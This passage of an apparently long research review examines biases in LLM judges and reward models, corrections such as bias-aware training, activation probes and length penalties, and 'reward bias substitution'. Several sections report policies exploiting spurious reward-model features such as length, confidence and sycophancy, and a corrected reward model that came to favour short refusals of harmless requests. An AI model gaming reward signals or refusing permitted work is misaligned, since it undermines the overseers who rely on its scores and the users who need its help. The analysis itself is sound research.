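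Some of these differences may also come from incidental details of training. Changing the model that wrote the initial reasoning examples from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.0 Flash lowered the bias-aware generative judge's JudgeBench score from 49.7% to 40.6% and raised its RMB score from 60.7% to 63.1%. A drop of 3.7 points is small next to that change on JudgeBench, and the benchmark scores were published without margins of error.

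### How much corrective data is too much

Zhou and colleagues also varied the number of biased pairs for every four ordinary ones in the generative judge's training data.

| Biased : ordinary pairs | BSR | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RMB | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:4 | 20.7 | 80.4 | 53.4 | 61.6 | 61.8 |
| 1:4 | 10.8 | 79.7 | 49.7 | 60.7 | 59.3 |
| 2:4 | 15.1 | 75.0 | 48.3 | 59.7 | 59.5 |
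| 3:4 | 11.1 | 72.3 | 51.7 | 57.3 | 58.2 |
| 4:4 | 11.9 | 75.2 | 48.0 | 53.2 | 56.5 |

The first addition of biased pairs, at a ratio of 1:4, brought all of the benefit. Raising the ratio to 4:4 left BSR slightly higher and lowered scores by another 4.5 points on RewardBench and 7.5 on RMB. Only RMB fell at every step. RewardBench recovered a little at the end, and BSR jumped to 15.1% at 2:4 for no apparent reason, so differences of a few points between neighbouring rows probably mean little.

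This is the clearest evidence of a trade-off between bias resistance and general accuracy within one fine-tuned judge. Zhou and colleagues think that too many biased examples dilute the signal about quality and encourage overfitting to the biasing features. There may be a simpler explanation if the training set stayed the same size, because a larger share of biased pairs would then leave fewer ordinary ones, which alone could reduce general accuracy. Training a judge on that smaller number of ordinary pairs alone would help to separate the two explanations.

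The reward model was less sensitive to the ratio of biased to ordinary wrong answers. Raising that ratio from 1 to 4 lowered BSR from 12.2% to 11.3% and reduced scores on the general benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.5 points.

### Higher scores on biased pairs than on clean ones

After bias-aware training, the generative judge was right on 72.1% of clean pairs and 77.4% of the same pairs with the cue. Both reward models were also more accurate with the cue. This is odd, because adding the cue should hardly change the accuracy of a judge that ignores it.

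There are two likely explanations. The Gemini filter may have made the altered pairs easier, or the judges may have overcorrected and learned to mark down any answer that contains the cue, which would raise their scores on the one-sided style tests.

The published figures allow a rough check. If a is a judge's accuracy on clean pairs and a′ its accuracy with the cue, the share of wrong verdicts that became right is

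(a′ − a(1 − BSR)) / (1 − a).

For the bias-aware generative judge, this rate is (0.774 − 0.721 × 0.892) / 0.279, or about 47%. The rates for Claude and the existing reward models come directly from counts of changed verdicts.

| Judge | Wrong verdicts that became right |
|---|---|
| Qwen generative, ordinary training | 26% |
| Qwen generative, bias-aware training | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 40% |
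| Qwen and Llama reward models, ordinary training | 24% and 25% |
| Qwen and Llama reward models, bias-aware training | 58% and 60% |
| Seven existing reward models | 29–48% |

Claude had none of this training, and its rate is not far below that of the bias-aware generative judge. A judge that started at 72.1% and changed its verdicts at Claude's rates would score about 75.9% on the biased pairs. Most of the generative judge's rise could therefore happen without overcorrection, because a judge with many wrong verdicts can improve a lot when an edit makes pairs clearer.

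The reward models' results are more suspicious. Their rates are higher than those of all seven existing reward models, and higher than the 50% expected if the edits turned every wrong verdict into a random guess, so something pushed them toward the right answer. Easier pairs may explain part of this, but a learned penalty for the cue probably contributes.

Separate results for each bias would help settle the matter. In training, GPT-4o put the gender and race features in the wrong answers, but in the test, identity remarks appear in the better answers. A judge that had learned to penalize these remarks would therefore do worse on the gender and race tests while improving on style.

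Zhou and colleagues publish no such breakdown for any of the judges they trained, and an increase in gender or race bias would barely change the overall score. Gender and race make up 624 of the 4,504 test pairs, and untuned Qwen has an average BSR of about 25% on them. If that doubled to 50%, the overall BSR would rise by only 3.5 points, which improvements on the other ten biases could easily outweigh. The fall from 26.9% to 10.8% is therefore good evidence only that bias-aware training reduces bias overall.

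### Removing a bias from a finished reward model

Developers can also correct a reward model without retraining it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for the direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a bias and then deleted it. The activations are the list of numbers, h, that the model computes just before it produces a score. To find the direction for uncertainty, for example, they collected activations for answers that begin "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and for the same answers without the hedge. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the probe p. The corrected activations are

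h′ = h − α(p · h)p,

where α sets the strength of the correction. If h = (3, 4) and p = (1, 0), the full correction (α = 1) gives (0, 4). The component along p disappears and the rest stays as it was.

The length-bias test measured how often five reward models preferred a correct solution of a school mathematics problem to an incorrect one. The correct solution was either concise or two to three times as long, with the same answer. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the correction.

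| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, scored at about chance when the correct solution was concise, and its 83.7% accuracy on verbose solutions came from a bias toward length. The developers of the four newer models had curated the training data to remove this bias, but those models rejected many correct solutions for being long. Fein and colleagues regard this as an overcorrection, and their probe reduced it in three of the four models with almost no loss of accuracy on concise solutions. The change in Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant.

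The probe for uncertainty also worked, but it weakened the preference for direct correct answers over hedged ones in the four newer models. Before the correction, a hedge at the start of a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. Afterwards, the penalty was between −3.6 and 1.8 points. A reward model that can identify the correct answer should still score it higher when it is stated directly than when it is hedged. The four newer models did so in 85–100% of cases before the correction and in only 56–77% afterwards, depending on the model and the dataset.

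In a related test, the researchers labelled answers "low", "medium" or "high" confidence and measured how well the label a model preferred matched its actual accuracy. The full correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. At half strength, the correction left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation unchanged. A correction strength that improves one judge can therefore make another worse, even when both come from the same developer.

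The probe nearly eliminated DeBERTa's strong preference for the last option on multiple-choice mathematics, but it had little effect on position bias in some of the other models.

Trying to correct sycophancy made two models less likely to follow correct suggestions. Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to the user's question and tried to remove the models' internal direction for agreeing with it. On one set of reasoning tasks, the share of wrong suggestions that Skywork-Qwen-8B followed fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions it couldn't answer unaided, the share of correct suggestions it followed also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On mathematics, AllenAI-Llama-8B followed more of the wrong suggestions (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and far fewer of the correct ones (27.6%, down from 96.3%). The models seem to use the same internal signal for good and bad reasons to agree, so deleting it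 removes both.

The reward models also remained biased towards the writing style of particular language models. All five gave somewhat higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37, and the researchers found no single direction that captured such preferences.

With the main probes combined, average accuracy on the RewardBench2 benchmark fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The claim of no significant harm relies on a statistical test that generously allows a loss of up to five points, and AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 1.9. The study tests each probe only on its own bias and on general accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the length probe, for example, changed position bias.

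### When two measures of length bias disagree

The correction for length appeared to worsen the length bias of one model, AllenAI-Llama-8B. On RewardBench2, whose answers are far more varied than the mathematics solutions used to build the probe, the correlation between that model's rewards and answer length rose from 0.369 to 0.441. For DeBERTa, the correlation fell from 0.611 to 0.067.

Fein and colleagues see the rise in the correlation between score and length, from 0.369 to 0.441, as a sign of success. The model had been too harsh on long answers, so an effective correction should raise their scores and therefore the correlation. This fits the controlled test, where the same probe made the model much better at recognizing long correct solutions. But a longer answer is sometimes better because it is more complete, so even a perfect judge's scores might correlate somewhat with length.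 Nobody measured how large that correlation should be on RewardBench2, so it is unclear whether 0.441 is closer to the ideal than 0.369.

The choice of measure can also make a correction look better than it is. Fein and colleagues compared their probe with an earlier method that adjusts rewards for length across a whole collection of answers. Measured across that collection, the earlier method cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a reward model is normally used to choose between answers to the same question. Among 64 answers to one question, the average correlation was 0.10 without correction, 0.116 with the earlier method and 0.04 with the probe. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the earlier method changed the correlation from +0.088 to −0.228, turning a mild preference for long answers into a stronger preference for short ones.

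The smaller correlation didn't always lead to better choices. In a comparison that controlled for length, the answers AllenAI-Llama-8B picked after the probe correction beat its earlier picks only 46.2% of the time. For the other four models, the figure was between 51.5% and 54.4%.

### Telling a judge to ignore the cue

Unlike fine-tuning, changing a prompted judge's instructions leaves its weights unchanged. Zhao and colleagues tried five increasingly strict prompts to stop judges from favouring answers with citations. The mildest asked for the better answer overall. The next added a warning not to prefer an answer merely because it looked well sourced, and the strictest told the judge to call a tie whenever both final answers were correct.

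To measure the side effects of the correction, they wrote 100 pairs in which both final answers were right but one was better supported. The better answer gave a complete chain of reasoning without citations, while the other had citations but left out a necessary step. Two annotators independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of the pairs. The table shows how often each judge chose the complete answer, in percent.

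| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| Warning about citations | 97.5 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 97.5 | 99.5 |
| Ignore citations and polish | 91.0 | 99.0 | 82.5 | 89.5 | 97.0 |
| Correctness first | 71.5 | 99.0 | 79.0 | 90.0 | 43.0 |
| Tie if both are correct | 11.0 | 2.0 | 15.0 | 25.5 | 52.0 |

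Claude lost 89 points between the first prompt and the last, and GPT-5.5 lost 98. Almost all the lost verdicts became ties. These figures overstate the problem, because the last prompt includes an explicit instruction to declare a tie when the answers differ only in their supporting detail. GPT-5.5 was following that instruction, and Zhao and colleagues present the prompt as a stress test, not a recommendation.

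The fourth prompt lets the judge use how complete the support is as a tiebreaker, yet Claude still lost 28.5 points and Gemma lost 57, while GPT-5.5 lost only one. The same instruction to disregard presentation thus made Claude and Gemma disregard substance as well, but barely affected GPT-5.5.

The mild warning may have been enough. On a separate set of pairs in which the cited answer was only slightly worse, GPT-5.5 chose that answer 50.5% of the time with the plain prompt and never with the mild warning. Claude and DeepSeek also stopped choosing it with the mild warning. Stricter prompts could not improve this result further for these judges, but they did make them worse at telling good support from poor.

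Zhao and colleagues recovered the lost verdicts by splitting the task in two. The judge first rewrites both answers as records of their claims, reasoning and missing support, with the citations removed, and then compares the records. Each of the five judges chose the better answer in at least 96.5% of cases. This costs five to six times as much as a single judgment. The judge may also be doing part of the judging in the first step, since it identifies missing support there.

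### Swapping the answers

The standard remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, once with the answers in each order, and to record a tie if the verdicts conflict. Soumik tested this on five prompted judges. On 200 adversarial items from LLMBar, swapping significantly lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 83.5% to 76.0%), GPT-4o (from 73.4% to 62.3%) and Llama 3.3 70B (from 66.5% to 60.0%). The drops for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were small and not significant.

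On MT-Bench, swapping raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 63.5% to 68.2%. Swapping produces more ties, which explains both the gain and the losses. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, while Flash did so for 4% before swapping and 13% afterwards, so the extra ties brought it closer to the human labels. On LLMBar, one answer is always better, so every extra tie is a mistake. These judges also had almost no position bias on identical answers, so there was little for swapping to correct.

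Asking judges to reason step by step reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for markdown formatting from 0.76 to 0.60, on a scale where zero is neutral, and left its length bias unchanged at 0.40. But it raised GPT-4o's preference for padded answers from −0.04 to +0.26. Across the 50 padded pairs, the number of verdicts for the longer answer minus the number for the shorter one rose by 15. Soumik suggests that the more elaborate prompt may lead judges to see the longer answer as more thorough.

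A judge's agreement with people can improve while its measured biases get worse. Claude agreed with the human labels on 58.0% of MT-Bench pairs with a basic prompt, and on 69.5% with reasoning, a scoring rubric and swapping together. But its preference for markdown rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its slight preference for shorter answers (−0.12) became a slight preference for longer ones (+0.14).

### Corrections that helped in several ways at once

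Other experiments found broad gains. An early and influential one is by Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, who identified six ways in which an attractive wrong answer can win:

- It is longer.
- It is full of specific details.
- It invents a document that the user forgot to attach.
- It continues a text when the user asked for something else.
- It answers a question inside the text instead of the user's own.
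- It repeats familiar knowledge that doesn't fit the request.

The last of these is closer to judgment error than to bias, since the judge misunderstands what the user asked.

To correct these faults, the researchers generated 8,504 pairs. For some, GPT-4 answered a similar but different question, producing a polished answer that missed the point. For others, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a deliberate flaw, such as a false fact or an omission. Asking GPT-4 directly for answers with a particular bias had worked poorly. The researchers then discarded pairs that were easy for each of two existing judges.

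Park and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 268,000 ordinary preference examples and another on the same data plus the new corrective pairs, which makes the comparison well matched. The second copy did better in every category of three general benchmarks and on the researchers' own test of the six faults. That test has only 80 items, or about 13 for each fault, so it can reveal a broad improvement but could easily miss a small decline in one category. The ordinary data alone raised average accuracy on the adversarial parts of LLMBar from 44.8% to 63.7%.

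The benefit was smaller on a different set of biases. When Zhou and colleagues added the OffsetBias pairs to the training data of their two reward models, BSR fell from 33.3% to 29.6% and from 31.2% to 27.7%. Training the Qwen model on their own biased examples, with the same loss, lowered BSR to 14.4%. Those examples have an advantage because they target the same 12 biases as the test, and a correction may work well mainly on the faults it was designed to fix.

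The paraphrase training by Wu and colleagues is a partial exception, since it also helped with kinds of alteration they had left out of the training data.

Model size also matters. When Zhou and colleagues applied bias-aware training to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the larger generative judges had a lower BSR and higher scores on the general benchmarks. In the reward models, BSR stayed low at every size while general accuracy rose. A small judge may therefore have to give up more accuracy than a larger one to become resistant to bias.

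## Why removing one weakness can enlarge another

Irrelevant cues tend to be correlated with one another, and many carry some information about quality. An answer may be long because it is complete, or sound confident because it is right. If developers remove a judge's reliance on one cue, the others still help predict the preference labels, and a model trained on the judge's scores can still exploit them. Whether the remaining biases grow depends on how the cues are correlated and how developers remove the first bias.

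### Retraining a judge and editing its scores

Suppose that people rate answers according to

r = 0.4L + 0.2C,

where L is length and C is expressed confidence. Both are standardized, so they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is c. The weights are arbitrary. A judge that imitates the ratings learns both.

To remove length bias, a developer could retrain the judge on the same ratings without letting it use length. Confidence is then the only cue left, and its best-fitting weight is

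Cov(r, C) / Var(C) = 0.2 + 0.4c.

If c = 0.5, so that long answers tend to be confident, the weight on confidence doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, because confidence now stands in for length. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. If c = −0.5, the weight falls to zero, so the judge has neither bias but also no basis for its judgments.

The developer could instead keep the judge and subtract 0.4L from its scores, which leaves 0.2C whatever the correlation. Problems can arise when someone trains an answering model, or policy, on the corrected scores. Training usually maximizes the policy's average score minus β times a measure of how far it has moved from its starting point, the reference policy. The best policy is

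π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β),

so high-scoring answers become more probable, especially when β is small. If L and C have a joint Gaussian distribution in the reference policy's answers, training shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the score, divided by β. Confidence therefore drifts by (0.2 + 0.4c)/β under the original score and by 0.2/β under the corrected one.

| Correlation c | Weight on confidence after retraining (0.2 before) | Drift in confidence, original score | Drift in confidence, length subtracted |
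|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4/β | 0.2/β |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2/β | 0.2/β |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2/β |

When c = −0.5, longer answers tend to be more hesitant, so the original score's reward for length exactly cancels its reward for confidence. Subtracting length removes this offset, and the policy becomes more confident. When c = 0.5, subtracting length halves the drift in confidence. Retraining therefore does harm when the correlation is positive, and subtraction does harm when it is negative.

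The two kinds of harm also appear in different tests. A bias test that makes an answer more confident without changing its length measures the judge's weight on confidence. It would detect that this weight doubled after retraining, but would find no change after subtraction. Measuring the confidence of a trained policy would show a change after subtraction but not after retraining. With c = 0.5, a policy trained on the retrained judge's scores drifts by 0.4/β, the same as under the original score.

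Real correlations can be positive or negative. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that language models sometimes write longer answers when they are unsure, because they add hedges. That would make length and confidence negatively correlated. They also analysed 14,375 responses by eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged every poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjustment for the model and the post.

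But when the models gave a bare verdict on the same posts, siding with the poster wasn't reliably associated with the length of their full responses. Lamparth and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a model trained to exploit only a reward model's length bias, or only its sycophancy bias, also came to exploit the other bias more. A developer therefore can't assume the sign of a correlation and has to measure it on the answers that matter.

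### Reward bias substitution

Lamparth and colleagues call it "reward bias substitution" when suppressing one bias of a reward model moves optimization onto another irrelevant feature. Their theory mainly concerns edits to the scores, such as the subtraction above.

Let R be the true quality of an answer, R̃ the reward model's score and Φ the list of features φ₁, φ₂ and so on. Developers normally measure bias on a fixed collection of prompts and answers, called the audit distribution. The linear reliance of the score on the features is

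g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[ΦR̃],

where E is the average over the audit distribution. These are the coefficients of the best linear approximation of the score, which in the example are 0.4 for length and 0.2 for confidence.

A single-axis mitigation is any change that brings one coefficient, gᵢ, closer to zero on the audit data. The standard version subtracts gᵢφᵢ from the score. This makes gᵢ exactly zero and leaves the other coefficients unchanged, so the mitigation will always appear to succeed if the same coefficients are checked on the same data. But a policy trained on the new score produces different answers, whose features may be correlated differently from those in the audit data.

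To classify what happens next, Lamparth and colleagues compare a policy π trained on the original score with a policy π′ trained on the corrected one. They use two quantities:

Δⱼ = E_π′[φⱼ] − E_π[φⱼ] and ΔJ = E_π′[R] − E_π[R].

Δⱼ is the change in the average of a feature other than the target, and ΔJ is the change in average true quality. Only spurious features count, meaning those that add no information about quality once we know the prompt and the other features.

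| True quality | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

They add a category, audit-distribution sensitivity, for methods whose outcome depends on the audit data. For example, a length correction might succeed when estimated from human labels but fail when estimated from a language model's labels.

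The right-hand column counts a feature as changed even if it falls, so it covers more than the word "substitution" suggests. When c = 0.5 in the example, subtracting length makes the policy less confident. If true quality didn't improve, the result would still count as bias substitution, even though both biases had shrunk. Results should therefore include the sign of Δⱼ along with the category.

### What tests on fixed answers can't distinguish

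According to the paper's first theorem, no score computed from the audit data alone can always distinguish four of these outcomes: successful mitigation, contaminated success, bias substitution and overcorrection. This is true even if the testers know the true quality of every audited answer.

The proof constructs four cases that differ only in the reference policy. In the audit data, three standardized features are independent of one another. True quality is φ₃, and the reward model's score is φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃. The correction removes φ₁ and leaves φ₂ + φ₃. In the reference policy's own answers, φ₁ has a correlation of ρ₁₂ with φ₂ and ρ₁₃ with φ₃. The same Gaussian calculation as before gives

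Δ₂ = −ρ₁₂/β and ΔJ = −ρ₁₃/β.

| ρ₁₂ | ρ₁₃ | Change in φ₂ | Change in true quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5/β | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5/β | +0.5/β | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5/β | −0.1/β | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5/β | Overcorrection |

The result is intuitive if φ₁ is length. Ceasing to reward length improves a policy if its longer answers tend to be worse, and harms it if they tend to be better. The audit data don't include the correlation between length and quality in the policy's answers, so no analysis of them can predict which will happen.

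In the harmful substitution case, φ₂ drifts less after the correction (1/β instead of 1.5/β). If ρ₁₂ were −0.5, the drift would instead grow from 0.5/β to 1/β and the rest of the proof would still hold, so the theorem doesn't depend on the broad definition of substitution.

The result does depend on three other assumptions. Scores and features must be bounded, which Lamparth and colleagues ensure by cutting off the Gaussian distributions at a large value. No feature can be an exact combination of the others. Almost every answer must also have a counterpart that differs from it in only one feature. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that real text can violate this last condition, since a very short answer has no room for many exclamation marks.

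The audit answers must also come from a source other than the reference policy. If they come from that policy, a developer who knows β can estimate what training will do by weighting each answer in proportion to exp(R̃/β). But the estimate is poor if training favours answers that the reference policy rarely gives.

According to the second theorem, testers can identify the outcome if they measure the features and true quality under both trained policies and know which features are spurious. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because Δⱼ and ΔJ determine the category. In practice this is difficult because true quality is what the reward model was supposed to estimate. Testers also have to choose the features in advance, so a bias they didn't list can grow unnoticed.

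Tests based only on rankings, such as pairwise accuracy, also miss changes in the scale of the scores. Multiplying all scores by a positive constant leaves every ranking unchanged, but it has the same effect on training as dividing β by that constant. Removing a feature usually changes the spread of the scores. In the two-cue example with c = 0, their standard deviation falls from 0.45 to 0.20, so the penalty for leaving the reference policy becomes more than twice as large relative to the scores.

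### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To test whether substitution occurs in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against a reward model from the Skywork series. They used GRPO, the method that Zhou and colleagues used to train generative judges. The training score was the reward model's score minus λn/100, where n is the number of tokens in the answer and λ sets the strength of the length penalty. They trained four copies at each of three values of λ.

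| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned after a user's challenge | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. It also made the model slightly more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change significantly, and neither did sycophancy (last row). Stated confidence also became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. The runs without a penalty stayed close to the original model in confidence and accuracy, so the penalty, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the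 damage.

The results resemble the example with c = −0.5, where confidence stays level until the developer removes the reward for length. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages hedging and that reward models score unhedged answers higher.

That explanation is only partly tested. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43. Rising confidence accounts for 0.04 of that growth and falling accuracy for 0.15, so the model became more overconfident mostly because it was wrong more often. A preference for confident wording doesn't obviously explain why accuracy fell so much. The researchers also didn't check whether the trained models refused more questions, or whether the reward model's preference for confidence drove the change.

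The fall in accuracy is large but imprecisely estimated. The 95% interval for accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52 at λ = 8, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 without a penalty. The differences at λ = 4 are too small to be conclusive. The experiment used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

The experiment also doesn't change the reward model's weights. It shows what can happen to a model trained on corrected scores, so it doesn't establish that correcting a judge for length makes its verdicts more easily swayed by confidence.

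### Published corrections under closer examination

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections for length on five reward models, using general chat prompts from AlpacaEval and mathematics problems from GSM8K. One was the probe that Fein and colleagues developed. The other was an earlier method that Fein and colleagues had compared with their probe. It fits a curve to reward and length across a collection of answers, then subtracts that curve from the rewards.

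The correlations in the table are between reward and length among 64 answers to one question, before and after the curve correction. The win rate, adjusted for length, compares the answers the reward model picked after the correction with those it picked before.

| Reward model | Correlation, AlpacaEval | Win rate, AlpacaEval | Correlation, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.297 → 0.015 | 32.8% → 32.3% |
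| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7% | 0.030 → 0.146 | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.022 → 0.112 | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2% | −0.005 → 0.134 | 71.9% → 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2% | −0.024 → 0.074 | 65.8% → 66.2% |

After the correction, the four newer models preferred shorter answers in chat and longer ones in mathematics, possibly because the curve mixes differences between questions with differences between answers to the same question. Hard mathematics problems probably receive longer solutions and lower scores. In a curve fitted to all the problems together, scores would then fall with length, and the correction would add reward for longer answers even though the model had almost no length preference within a single problem.

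Most of the practical effects were small, and the largest was AllenAI-Llama-8B's loss of 3.6 points in mathematics. Since the researchers didn't measure confidence, sycophancy or other features of the chosen answers, they can't say whether the losses come from substitution or from overcorrection. Choosing the best of 64 answers also only roughly approximates training a policy.

Correcting for length with a fixed slope can cause a similar problem within one collection. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that reward rises steeply with length among short answers, flattens among longer ones and sometimes falls slightly among the longest. Subtracting one average slope would therefore leave some preference for length among short answers and create a preference for brevity among long ones.

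Zhao, Cai and colleagues had a small model learn the curve, then trained the reward model to make its scores uncorrelated with the curve's predictions. Accuracy fell on the 58% of test pairs in which people had preferred the longer answer and rose on pairs in which they had preferred the shorter one. They argue that the model lost a shortcut rather than its ability to judge, since always choosing the longer answer would score 100% on the first group. Their explanation is plausible, and policies trained or selected with the corrected model had better length-controlled win rates. But penalizing all correlation with length also removes any information that length gives about completeness.

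*A Long Way to Go* (2024), by Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in a reward model's training data. According to Lamparth and colleagues, this lowered the correlation between reward and length on one dataset from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Without length, the reward model had little other information for telling preferred answers from rejected ones.

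*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) may describe a case of one bias replacing another in a reward model. The researchers reweighted the training pairs to reduce the model's reliance on style, then retrained it. Accuracy on one set of easy safety items fell by 44 points. They traced the drop to pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. Those pairs now counted for less, and the model shifted toward short refusals of harmless requests. The shift could be a new bias or a loss of useful information about when to refuse, and the published results aren't enough to tell which.

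Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works, including these two, for evidence that a correction had improved a policy without substitution. Five showed a fall in true quality in at least one setting, though for two of the five the only evidence is the re-tests above. Another 12 reported better policies but didn't track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 didn't isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's answers.

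None of the 30 works surveyed measured confidence in the answers of a trained or selected policy. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, the work that trains on tied pairs, went further than most by measuring refusals. It found that its reward model raised refusals of harmless prompts by 0.1–0.7 points compared with the uncorrected one. The survey doesn't show that most corrections fail, because a correction can succeed even if no one has measured everything needed to prove it.

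### Learning to ignore too much

Training for noise robustness can also teach a judge to ignore changes that matter. Researchers first studied this problem, called excessive invariance, in image classifiers. A classifier is too invariant if its label stays the same when a small change turns the image into something else, and too sensitive if its label changes when a tiny change leaves the image's meaning intact. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that defences against excessive sensitivity made classifiers less accurate on attacks that exploit excessive invariance.

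Some of those classifiers came with a proof that no change to an image below a certain size could alter the label they assigned. Tramèr and colleagues found smaller changes that altered the correct label, according to human annotators. A classifier that had labelled the original image correctly was therefore guaranteed to mislabel the changed one.

Text can have the same problem. "Take 50 mg" and "Take 5 mg" differ by one keystroke, and one of them may be dangerous. Suppose the correct dose deserves a score of 1 and the wrong one a score of 0, but a noise generator has produced the second from the first and labelled the pair as equivalent. A judge that gives them scores u and v might minimize

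(u − 1)² + v² + λ(u − v)²,

where the last term, like the penalty in the paraphrase training by Wu and colleagues, discourages different scores for the two versions. The solution has u − v = 1/(1 + 2λ). With λ = 0 the gap is 1, and with λ = 2 it is only 0.2.

The judge still ranks the correct dose higher, but other cues can now more easily overturn that ranking. If confident wording adds 0.3 to a score, it can reverse a gap of 0.2 but not a gap of 1. Noise training could therefore increase a judge's measured susceptibility to confident wording without changing how much weight the judge gives it. This only happens when the training pairs include changes of meaning, or when the judge generalizes from harmless edits to harmful ones.

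Training on noisy text may also increase bias because noise damages some irrelevant cues less than relevant ones. Typos damage words, but they hardly affect an answer's length, layout or position. Suppose a judge must rely on either wording or length. Wording identifies the better answer in 90% of clean pairs and 60% of noisy ones, while length identifies it in 70% of both. If q is the share of training pairs that are noisy, wording is right in 90 − 30q percent of cases, so length becomes the better choice once q exceeds two thirds. A real judge would combine the cues, but heavy noise would still push it toward length.

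Tramèr and colleagues attribute excessive invariance to "overly-robust predictive features" in standard datasets. These features help predict the label and withstand small changes to the input, so a classifier can be stable and mostly accurate without using finer details.

These links remain hypotheses for judges. Chen and colleagues found steady judges that missed most harmful edits, but they didn't train those judges on noise. Xu and Gao's fine-tuned judges learned their shortcut from ordinary training data, not from noisy examples. Wu and colleagues did train reward models to be steady, but the accuracy those models lost on clean text may only reflect a shortcut specific to the benchmark.

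### Precedents in computer vision

Image classifiers provide direct evidence that training on noise can worsen another kind of robustness. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues found that classifiers trained on images with random noise coped better with noise but worse with fog and changes of contrast.

Random noise mostly disturbs fine detail, so training on it encourages a classifier to rely on broad patterns of light and dark. Fog and contrast changes disturb those broad patterns, so the same training can make the classifier worse at handling them. Typos and length bias might be related in the same way, with typos as the fine detail and length as the broad pattern, but nobody has tested this in a judge. The comparison is loose because fog makes an image harder to read, while a padded answer stays readable and can bias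 the judge toward a particular verdict.

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), by Li, Evtimov and colleagues, is a closer precedent for trading one bias for another. Its images contained more than one shortcut, such as a background and an object that often appeared with the correct label. When developers corrected a classifier for one labelled shortcut, it came to rely more on the unlabelled one. This is the result we would expect from the retraining example when cues are positively correlated. Both shortcuts pointed to the same label in most training images, so a classifier that could no longer use one could still predict most labels from the other.

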